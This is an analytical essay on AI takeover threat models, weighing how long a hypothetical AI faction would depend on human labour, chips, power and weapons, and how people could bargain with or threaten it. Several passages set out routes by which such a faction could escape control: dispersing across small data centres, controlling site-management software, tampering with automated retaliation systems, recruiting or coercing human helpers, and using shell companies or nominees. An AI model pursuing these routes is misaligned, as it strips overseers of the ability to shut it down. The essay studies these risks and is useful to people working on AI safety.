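The speed at which tractors replaced horses is also only a loose guide. Horses live for decades and tractors cost money, so the number of horses fell more slowly than their usefulness did. Drivers reacted sooner. Hindustan Times' *Youngsters are AI-proofing their future careers* cites research in which the number of young Americans becoming drivers of horse teams fell by a third in the 1910s, well before employment in the trade collapsed in the 1920s. The fall in hiring of young workers in the ADP data resembles that early stage, but a fall with other causes would look the same. Software spreads faster than tractors did, and the main limits on how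 fast it replaces thinking work are the supply of chips and the time firms need to reorganize. Those limits have held so far, since employment in the most exposed occupations was still growing three and a half years after ChatGPT.

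## Physical work and access: how long AI needs human hands

The limits on how fast software can take over thinking work are largely physical, because people have to make the chips and keep the electricity on. An AI faction that could do every computer job would still need people to do that work, so its independence in physical work, θ, is close to 0 today.

AI still depends on people for many physical jobs. Crews run power stations and repair lines and transformers after storms. Technicians in data centers replace failed servers, pumps and fans. Chip plants need engineers on every shift, as well as silicon, gases and spare parts that other people mine, refine and deliver. Construction workers build new plants. Much of this work takes access as well as skill, since a person can unlock a door, open a cabinet or crawl under a floor where no machine fits yet.

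### If the people left

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably stop running because it would lose electricity.

A data center has a small staff for its size, and its servers could run unattended for a while, losing capacity as parts failed. The power supply would fail sooner. By informal estimates that nobody has tested, a grid without operators would run for days, or two weeks at most, and backup generators stop when their fuel runs out. A region with plenty of hydroelectric power would probably last longer than one whose power stations need regular deliveries of coal.

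Without human workers, a chip plant would stop almost at once, but the chips already in data centers would go on working for years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss how hard it would be to restart the plant. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who has covered robots and self-driving cars. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that AI may have learned these things by then, since automating the work would be profitable, or may be able to work them out from textbooks and trial and error.

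How quickly a strike would hurt a faction depends on what the strikers withhold. Shutting down the grid would hurt it within days, but would also cut off the strikers' own water pumps, refrigerators and hospitals. Withholding new chips would harm people much less, but a faction could withstand it for years unless a rival was still getting chips. In both cases, the strikers' leverage depends on whether they can hold out longer than the faction.

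### How many people AI needs

Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep itself running and growing after every human had died. She wants a map of everything AI production requires, so she can judge how far off that is. The map would show which steps people do and how many of those people could disappear without affecting the AIs. Without one, she guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees.

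Cotra and Lee disagree about how far the number of human workers needed could fall before robots can do everything. Cotra suggests that millions of robots might need only thousands of people to do the remaining odd jobs. Lee thinks it would take far more, because those jobs are scattered around the world. Someone has to be at a mine in Chile when a machine there jams, and someone else has to crawl under a building to connect a fiber cable.

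Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and leave the rest to a person. Suppose this happens at a mine with a hundred workers, and one stays to do what the machines can't. If the mine stops without that person, the faction is as dependent as before, as in the design-and-checking example. That miner has more leverage than any of the hundred had, and a small group of such workers would find it easier to act together, but a faction would also find it easier to pay, threaten or replace them.

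### Humanoid robots in 2026

Robots are one way AI could stop depending on human hands. Humanoid robots matter most here because they could use the same doors, stairs and tools as people. Companies began making them in quantity only recently. The research firm Omdia expected about 13,000 shipments worldwide in 2025, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026).

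Shipment counts for 2026 are much higher but differ widely. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from one research firm, more than 22,000 from another, Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. Counterpoint's total for the first nine months was over 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of Chinese shipments for the year from 28,000 to 50,000.

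Few of these robots do the work that an AI faction would need. Entertainment, performance, research and recording training data account for more than 60 percent of shipments, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026*. Vedomosti reports that use in factories and warehouses is still mostly experimental, though Counterpoint's analysts expect more noticeable growth there in the first half of 2027.

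The average price of a robot was 29,600 dollars in the first half of 2026, down from 37,000, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ (*Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı*). 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) uses a rule of thumb from solar panels and other industries, in which costs fall by 20 percent each time production doubles. Ten doublings would then cut the cost of a robot from 100,000 dollars to about 10,000. IDC's shipments rose more than fivefold over the year, or about 2.4 doublings, so the rule implies a price near 21,600 dollars, well below the actual average. One year of prices is weak evidence, though, because the mix of large and small models changed and sellers' prices can move differently from their costs.

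Company targets have been a poor guide to how many humanoid robots they will make. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* lists Tesla's plan to make 5,000 of its Optimus robots in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026. Tesla is not on IDC's list of the ten largest suppliers for the first half of 2026, although the company in tenth place shipped only dozens of robots. Robots that Tesla keeps for its own factories may not count as shipments, but its 2026 target still looks very far off.

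Shipment counts also leave out how long a robot works before it breaks. Lee considers durability the main commercial obstacle, along with hands that cannot yet match human touch. A low purchase price doesn't help much if an elbow motor wears out after a week and the robot must go back to the factory. For most tasks, he says, a simpler machine is cheaper and sturdier and can do 90 percent of the job, with a person carrying the parts to it.

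### From 60,000 robots to 30 million

The number of robots would have to double about nine times to replace the people AI needs, assuming for now that each robot replaces one person. Omdia's figure for 2025 and Counterpoint's for the first nine months of 2026 add up to about 51,000 robots, so 60,000 is a reasonable round number for the stock at the end of 2026. One reading of Cotra's "tens of millions" puts the workforce at 30 million, which is 500 times that stock, and nine doublings multiply it by 512.

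| Time for the stock to double | Basis | Years to 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Growth in humanoid shipments, first half of 2026 (Counterpoint) | 4.5 |
| 1 year | Long-run rate in Binder's model of a fully automated economy | 9 |
| 3 years | Average across types of robot today (Epoch AI) | 27 |

The other assumptions matter less than the doubling time. A robot that works around the clock could replace about four people on ordinary shifts, which means two fewer doublings are needed, while working at half a person's speed means one more is needed.

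Humanoid robot shipments are unlikely to keep doubling every six months. *How fast could robot production scale up?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, identifies a shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move slowly and exactly. Epoch AI estimates that current supply caps humanoid production at about 500,000 a year. At that pace of doubling, shipments would reach the cap in under two years, and making 30 million robots at 500,000 a year would take 60 years. Epoch AI expects the cap to rise as suppliers respond, but new factories take time to open. IDC forecasts 750,000 shipments in 2030, a fortieth of the 30 million.

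Durability matters more as the number of robots grows. Keeping 30 million robots at work takes 6 million new ones a year if each lasts five years, and 30 million a year if each lasts only one.

### Robots that build robots

These forecasts assume that people go on running the factories. Growth could be much faster if robots made the robots, the parts and the factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, estimates how much faster. He begins with official tables of what each American industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into a ton of aluminum. He adds the equipment each industry uses and how quickly it wears out. He then assumes that robots and computers replace every worker, and calculates how fast the industries together could grow if they reinvested everything they made.

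*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical series behind the article, estimates that an automated economy's output would double about every 1.2 years with factories running as they do now. This assumes that a robot costs 30,000 dollars and that a computer performing 10^15 operations a second can match a human brain. If robots cost ten times as much and AI needs ten times the computing, output doubles every 2.1 years. An estimate that includes factories running day and night, more expensive mining and energy, and construction time also gives 1.2 years, or about 2.2 if people consume part of the output. Growth would be this fast mainly because an automated economy could reinvest far more of what it produces. Extra factories are of little use today because there would be no workers to staff them, but an automated economy could build the workers too. The cost of robots at 30,000 dollars each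 slows growth only slightly, because a robot that does 30 dollars' worth of work an hour, around the clock, covers its price in six weeks.

The present economy could not start growing at that rate, because it makes too few machines and too little metal. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy output takes about four years to double after full automation, and the number of robots grows from near zero to tens of millions in the first few years. Binder holds consumption at today's level and lets a planner direct all investment, so a real economy would probably take longer. But he also keeps today's production methods, which companies designed around human workers, and he thinks that makes his estimates too slow.

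All of this assumes AI that can do any human job, including the physical ones. Binder considers what would happen if one task in twenty still needed people. He argues that production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because people freed from the other nineteen tasks could move to the last one. That is a good reason to think a few tasks that still need people would not stop growth. They could still matter for bargaining, though, because if the remaining task is essential, θ can stay near zero while the economy grows twentyfold.

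### Hiring the people AI needs

A faction could also stop depending on humanity as a whole by finding enough people to work for it, because the work could then continue even if everyone else refused. A workforce of thirty million would be about one in 270 of the world's population. If better machines cut the requirement to a million, the faction would need one person in 8,000, and if they cut it to 10,000, it would need one in 800,000.

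In Mohseni's terms, the AI's dependence on humans would be as high as ever, but suppliers who undercut one another would get little in return. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through willing people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions, and that this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. He hopes people would not put up with it. Workers directed this way would need much less skill of their own, so almost anyone nearby could replace them. People with knowledge the AI lacks, like the engineers in Taiwan, would keep more leverage, and rival factions would bid for them.

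Recruitment would be harder than the fractions make it look. The faction needs helpers at particular mines, substations and chip plants, and a helper's neighbours can lock the gate or call the police. It also has to supply its helpers with food, spare parts and protection, which takes more people. If it has few helpers, it has to worry that they will unite. Cotra still thinks that once the number of helpers needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced people becomes a serious part of any scenario in which AI takes control.

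Nobody has measured how many people would work for an AI faction, because no such faction exists. Many would presumably do it for pay, as they do for employers whose aims they don't share, and some might not know who was paying them. Others would need persuading, and there is some evidence about persuasion.

### The 2026 persuasion experiments

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether AI is more persuasive than skilled people. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI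 about a non-political topic.

AI shifted opinions by about 14 points more than the control chat in the first two experiments. It beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. It also beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points, although they had picked the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and could win up to 1,000 pounds. Coaching against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

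The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words a message with almost no delay, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

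The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a one-pound bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions among those who answered had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

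The experiments can't show how many people would repair a substation for an AI against their government's wishes, which is a much bigger step than giving away part of a pound. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers by text, for a median of 14 minutes in the opinion experiments, and the AI argued for positions the researchers had assigned. Friends, colleagues and unions might have more influence than a stranger does, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test persuaders whom the participants already knew. The results are also average shifts in opinion, whereas a faction that needs one person in 8,000 cares about the most receptive few. Fading may matter less to a faction that can talk to its helpers every day, but it is not known whether repeated conversations sustain an effect.

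### Slow robots or fast ones

Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. Both estimates are judgments without a model behind them.

Lee expects that after somebody builds a humanoid robot that can do what a person can, it will take another ten to twenty years before there are 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair. He bases this on earlier machines that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the discussion, he watched Starship's small wheeled robots deliver lunches at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company grew, but the robots still aren't everywhere, probably because of repairs, human upkeep and thin profits. A decade ago, Waymo's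 driving software handled about 99 percent of situations correctly, and getting the rest right took years.

Cotra answers that robots are probably limited mainly by their software, which is improving quickly. In support, Binder notes that people have handled radioactive material through remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two fingers and no sense of touch. If crude hands are enough when a person controls them, better AI could make existing robots useful quite suddenly. The argument is weakest on cost. Companies used remote-controlled arms only where a person could not go, and an arm that can do a job may still be too expensive to maintain for ordinary work.

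One test would be to have skilled people remotely operate current humanoids in a power station or chip plant. If they could do most of the repairs at a reasonable speed, the remaining obstacle would be software, which would strongly support Cotra's view. Otherwise, better AI alone would not help much. Records of the robots' working hours between breakdowns and their repair costs per hour would directly test Lee's objection.

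Lee and Cotra also interpret the spread of automation differently. Lee would take rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids as a sign that people will keep an essential role, because specialized machines leave the last 1 percent of the work to them. Cotra would count any machine that takes over a step in making chips or power, humanoid or not, as reducing AI's need for people. The growth in robot use that Counterpoint expects in factories and warehouses in early 2027 will help test both views if companies keep the robots after the pilots end and employ fewer people beside them.

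## Control of chips, electricity and weapons

Control of chips, electricity and weapons gives people two kinds of bargaining power over a faction. They can supply something it needs, as a chipmaker or a power company does, or they can threaten to switch off, seize or destroy its computers. A faction with enough robots to maintain its own machines would have no use for human repair crews, but people could still cut its power or bomb its data centers.

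Many assets both make the faction dependent on humans and let humans impose costs on it. If every human vanished overnight, the output the faction lost would measure its dependence, 1 − θ. The imposed cost, γ, is the further loss that people could cause by staying and acting against it. For example, a power station might run for days without a crew, but a crew could shut it down in minutes.

Threatening to attack an AI adds little to human bargaining power while the AI depends heavily on people. If it could make 100 units with human help and only 20 without, a strike by human workers would reduce its output by 80 units, and an attack could remove at most the remaining 20. This limit is the condition γ ≤ θ in Mohseni's proof.

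Leverage from supplies and leverage from threats also weaken in different ways. Supply leverage falls when the faction finds a substitute, such as another seller, its own chip plant or software that needs fewer chips. Growth in the AI's output does not by itself reduce supply leverage, but it makes a threat of fixed size matter less. Defences weaken threats further, and a threat ends at once if people lose control of the switch or the weapon.

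### What weakens control of chips and power

Electricity is quick to withhold but fairly easy to replace, because a data center's owner can install generators or solar panels, or buy from another supplier. A chip embargo takes longer to hurt, but a faction that lost its supplier would struggle to find another because very few companies can make the best chips.

Control of chips weakens as software needs less hardware to do the same work. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If the same pace applied to running a faction's systems, a faction that needs a 100-megawatt data center today would need 50 megawatts in eight months and 12.5 in two years. A government that watched only the largest sites would by then have lost track of the faction. The estimate covers training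 up to 2023, so it only illustrates how quickly a hardware limit can loosen.

Gains in computing efficiency help the side that controls chips as well as the faction it cuts off, so they help the faction less if it has to compete. Suppose a coalition of chipmakers cut a faction off from nine tenths of the chips it wanted. If the computing needed for a given task halved every eight months, the faction could do today's work with the remaining tenth after about 27 months. But a rival with full access would have made the same gains and would still have ten times as much effective computing. The faction would soon stop needing the coalition if it only wanted to survive, but not if it wanted to beat its rival.

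Open models, whose files anyone can download and run, remove another point of control. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off its users, but nobody can recall an open model. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. With a lag that short, a developer can't control access to a given level of capability for long. Chips still limit what people can do with the files, since a faction running an open model on a few machines can't do much.

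The spread of data centers across owners and countries matters more for switching an AI off than for selling it chips. If an AI faction can run on any of ten owners' machines, all ten must refuse it at once to shut it down, and each gains by being the one that still hosts it. Borders restrict access to chips less than they seem to, because people can use chips in another country over a network. In November 2026 Washington tightened its limits on such remote access. According to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026), experts said this closed a loophole that had helped China reach billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Even a government that wants to keep chips from a rival has companies at home that want to sell them. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the United States permits some sales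 to China under license, including Nvidia's H200 processors.

Computing is easier to switch off when it is concentrated in a few places. Developers train their largest models on very large numbers of closely connected chips, which puts much of the computing in a few enormous buildings that are hard to hide and easy to disconnect. A faction trying to avoid a shutdown would have good reason to prefer many smaller sites, even if they were less efficient.

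AI systems that run the sites weaken both supply and threat. Software that balances the load, schedules repairs and controls entry replaces staff, which raises θ, and it puts the AI between the owner and the machines. An owner might keep the legal right to shut a faction down but not know which servers it occupied, and might have to send the order through a system that the faction controlled. A breaker that a person can open by hand avoids this, as long as the site still employs someone who knows which breaker to open. Companies would save money by cutting that job, and each would bear only a small part of the resulting loss in human leverage.

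### Who profits from the chokepoint

If a faction would give up 30 of its 100 units rather than lose its chips, whoever can cut off the chips can ask for those 30 units, and bargaining theory provides no reason to share them with anyone else. The elite in Mohseni's example is in this position. Mohseni describes the question of how such a group would treat everyone else as the alignment question applied to people instead of AI.

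So far, governments have used control of chips against each other. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a report for The Epoch Times, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on the need to stay ahead of China in AI and on the danger of attacks using Chinese models. Donald Trump has said that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI, for superintelligence, is his administration's term for AI). A government with that aim would presumably look first for terms that helped it against its rival, and a faction could offer such terms.

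The holder might even use its advantage to harm other people. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a United States whose AI is so far ahead that it could "trample" other countries, meaning threaten their survival. They are not certain such an advantage is possible, but they take the fear of it seriously enough to ask how the United States could reassure others. American control of the chips would do little to reassure people in those countries.

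Threats can benefit more people than control over supplies can. If a government deterred an AI faction from taking farmland anywhere in the world, farmers everywhere would benefit without paying. But the government chooses what to make threats over, and it would be more likely to risk a conflict over its own territory than over someone else's.

### A threat of fixed size against a growing AI

Suppose an AI no longer needs people at all (θ = 1), and people need a quarter of all resources to be as well off as before AI. People can destroy a fixed 0.4 units of the AI's output. At capability 1 the AI can make 1 unit, so people can destroy 40 percent of it (γ = 0.4), and the AI would concede up to 40 percent of the resources to avoid the damage. At capability 2 it can make 2 units, so γ falls to 0.2 and the AI would concede at most 20 percent. People now get less than the quarter they need, although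 their weapons work as well as before.

| Capability of the AI | γ if people can destroy 0.4 units | Is a quarter of the resources within reach? | Damage needed to keep it in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Yes | More than 0.25 units |
| 1.6 | 0.25 | No, exactly at the limit | More than 0.4 units |
| 2 | 0.20 | No | More than 0.5 units |
| 4 | 0.10 | No | More than 1 unit |

If capability doubles every year, the AI passes the limit of 1.6 after about eight months. If it doubles every four years, that takes about two years and eight months. A fixed threat loses half its value each time the AI's output doubles, whatever the weapons are.

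Arsenals can grow too, but slowly. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* cites a US estimate that China had 500 operational nuclear warheads in 2023 and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030. Observers consider this a rapid buildup, but it means doubling in about seven years. A threat that grew at that pace would still shrink relative to an AI's output if that output doubled faster.

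People may also come to need fewer resources. If resources became twice as productive for people while capability rose from 1 to 2, people would need only an eighth of the resources, and a γ of 0.2 would be more than enough. People can therefore meet their needs with a shrinking γ if AI makes resources more productive for them as fast as it does for itself. Mohseni doubts that this can go on forever, because technology can reduce the amount of land, food and energy people need only up to a point.

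The share of an AI faction's output that people could disable, γ, also depends on how the faction grows. Suppose it runs on ten equal data centers and people could disable four of them. If it doubles its output by building ten more that people can't disable, γ falls from two fifths to one fifth. If it instead gets twice as much from every chip, γ stays at two fifths. Efficiency gains therefore weaken a chip seller's position but not a threat against the chips, until the faction uses the spare capacity to spread out.

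Financial penalties weaken in the same way. Patell and Guest point out that sums that look very large today could seem trivial after massive economic growth. They are discussing what it would cost the United States to break a promise, but a fine on an AI company would have the same problem.

An AI could also remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI might help an attacker find nuclear warheads, missiles and submarines, and so destroy them before anyone could use them. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US arms control officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discuss whether AI could make the oceans transparent enough to expose submarines. Patell and Guest are more cautious, noting that an attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear, which would require meeting a long list of demanding technical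 conditions.

That argument concerns states, which would consider the loss of a single city unbearable. An AI has no cities of its own, and if it kept copies of itself and spare factories in many places, it might see a nuclear strike only as lost output. It might then accept a risk of retaliation that no government would. Nuclear weapons might therefore deter an AI less than they deter other governments, even if every missile survived.

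### Threats that ruin the people who make them

In the inequality, γ is the loss that would follow if talks failed, which assumes that people would carry out their threat. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy in the 1950s and 1960s, explained that threats are often hard to believe because carrying one out after it has failed usually just makes things worse for both sides. A threat works only if the other side expects the threatener to prefer acting when the time comes, or to have no choice.

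In a numerical example, people had a payoff of 0.63 before AI, and an AI now offers them a deal worth 0.32. They threaten to bring down the power grids that feed it, which would also stop their own water pumps and hospitals and leave them with 0.1. If the AI holds to its offer, carrying out the threat would leave them 0.22 worse off than accepting. If the AI expects them to work this out, it ignores the threat, however much damage the strike would do. Threatening nuclear strikes on data centers near cities has the same problem on a larger scale.

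Schelling's answer was a threat that leaves something to chance. A party creates a situation that might get out of hand, for example by putting its forces on alert, instead of promising a disaster that nobody would choose. Suppose the AI would lose 10 units by giving in and 80 in open conflict. An AI that cares only about its expected output should give in once the risk of conflict passes one in eight. People could accept that risk more easily than certain ruin. In the example above, they would lose about 0.03 on average if the AI stood firm and gain 0.31 if it gave way. But the risk has to be real, so sooner or later one of these confrontations will end in conflict.

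A threat to disconnect one data center is easier to believe than a larger threat, because the owner would lose only some revenue and people could do it without hurting themselves much. Such threats would be more powerful if AIs were split into rival factions, since a faction that lost a tenth of its computing power could lose the contest with its rivals. They would also be more dangerous, because a rival that stood to gain would have a strong reason to persuade people to carry them out.

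*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had language models play out nuclear crises against each other, which provides some evidence on how AI systems respond to threats. The opponent de-escalated on its next turn after only 77 (27 percent) of the 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and Claude 34, with about the same rate of success. In their written reasoning, though, the models judged an opponent's credibility by how far it had acted on its earlier threats, and GPT-5.2 often had not. That reputation was a poor guide in scenarios with a deadline, where GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive and won all three of its matches against Claude.

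This result comes from a game in which AIs threatened other AIs, and an opponent that backed down might have done so without the threat. It still fits Schelling's account, in which an explicit threat has little effect without a record of following through. Humanity has no such record with AI factions, and could build one only by accepting the harms of conflict while the stakes were still low.

### When command passes to machines

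Growth weakens a threat gradually, but people could lose control of a weapon in a day. In the earlier example with an independence of 0.8, an imposed cost of 0.1 was enough for people to still get the quarter they need. If that cost came entirely from weapons and the AI's systems gained command of them, the most the AI would concede would immediately drop from 30 to 20 percent. The terms could then get even worse, because the AI could use the weapons against people, who would have less if talks failed and so would settle for less.

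Automation can make a threat more credible if people keep control of the system. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, to ensure that its missiles would launch even if an attack had killed its leaders. A machine that retaliates automatically solves Schelling's problem of making a threat believable when carrying it out would be ruinous, because nobody has to make that choice at the last moment. But if an AI could alter the machine's instructions or feed it false readings, it could take over this threat more easily than one that depends on a human decision.

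People could also lose command of nuclear weapons without handing it over. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball describes commanders with little time choosing from options drawn up by an algorithm. He also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment. Kimball's concern is accidental war between states, but the same mechanism would help an AI faction. A president who sees only what the faction's systems display may hold launch authority but never learn of a reason to use it against the faction. To keep their leverage, humans need control over early warning and communications as well as the order to fire.

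Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) gives a reason to expect a slower loss. Military organisations absorb new technology through training, doctrine and routine, which takes years even when the technology changes every few months. A sudden, complete handover is therefore unlikely in the near future, but humans could still lose control gradually as each office adopts one more tool, without anyone noticing the loss or deciding to give up control.

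### Commitments on nuclear weapons

No nuclear-armed state openly argues that AI should decide on a launch, but by late 2026 none had committed by treaty to prevent it. Perry World House observes that governments readily disavow the idea but have not yet formally committed to renouncing it.

The clearest statement on human control of nuclear weapons came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step that leaves much to do. They write that the Pentagon has so far used AI mainly for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and that nuclear operations are a lower priority, though work on the cybersecurity of nuclear command has gone ahead.

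In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six of the nine countries against were nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. A state can oppose the resolution without favoring automated launches. The US delegation objected that a companion text on military AI in general could lead to centralized global control of a critical technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Still, two thirds of the states with nuclear weapons voted against a demand whose main principle most of them say they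 accept.

India told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026 that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

After Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) quotes the Chinese news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI remains under human control, which is broader and includes no specific commitments. Bessent's wording doesn't define which actions count as major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council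 told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on AI recommendations.

The same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They gave no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February without a successor.

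In early December, the parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons. All nine of those states boycotted the parties' meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

Kimball considers the principle of keeping a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because governments have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways to hold one another to account. He proposes a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, and technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give people more time to decide. Extra time would help against a manipulative AI as well as a faulty one, since officials could check its information against other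 sources.

### Autonomous weapons

Governments have moved further on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, but have agreed only to continue talks. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining such weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). In October, 163 states voted at the UN for negotiations on rules. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons*, 2026).

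A week of talks on autonomous weapons followed in Geneva in November, under a convention on conventional weapons that 128 countries have ratified. Seven of those countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a rulebook. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord over two years, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). A group of government experts will develop the text and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

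Activists say that drones able to strike targets on their own have appeared in a few cases in conflict zones but are not yet widely used. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports growing alarm over autonomous weapons in Sudan, Ukraine and the Middle East. US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Frudd reports that two Senate bills introduced in June to preserve human accountability and soldiers' skills had not passed.

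Autonomous weapons could reduce people's leverage more than AI in nuclear command, even though each weapon does far less damage. Soldiers can refuse orders, so a government or faction that needs an army has to keep enough of them willing to fight. Autonomous drones remove that check, and a faction with enough of them could defend its data centers against people trying to shut the centers down. The Geneva experts have until 2028 to produce their text, but any member of the convention could then block it because the convention works by consensus.

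## Legal standing: what it is worth while courts still bind

As long as police and soldiers carry out court orders, people can also offer an AI faction legal standing. A person can own property, sign contracts, sue and hold public office. A company can do all of these except hold office. An AI system can do none of them, because current law treats it as the property of whoever made it. Salib and Goldstein (2026) give an example in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. If somebody promises an AI computing time in return for a vaccine design and then breaks the promise, the AI cannot sue. Even if they keep the promise, the AI's owner can take the computing time away or delete the AI.

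A faction might pay for human legal standing because operating without it is expensive. With a lease on a data center, it could call the police about intruders instead of hiring guards. Suppose it must pay in advance for 100 units of computing, and one seller in ten keeps the money without delivering. Buying through a company whose contracts courts enforce would save it about 10 units, so it would pay up to that much to use one. Factions that don't trust each other could also trade through such companies if both expected a court to enforce the deal.

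People's legal standing can lose its value in two ways. Legislatures can give AI systems standing of their own, which ends people's monopoly on it. Or courts can lose the power to make a faction obey, which leaves standing worth little. Granting standing is a political choice that legislatures can postpone, but courts could lose their power to enforce very quickly, without anyone choosing it.

### Nominees and shell companies

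Humans' monopoly on legal standing is already weaker than it looks, because a faction needs only one person's consent to use a human name. A nominee holds property or a post in their own name on someone else's behalf, and a shell company, which has little business of its own, can do the same.

American company law does little to prevent this. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, so a faction would need a human nominee there. But *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that many states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it. The US Treasury has also exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. The law professors Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki have argued that software could control a company through existing legal forms.

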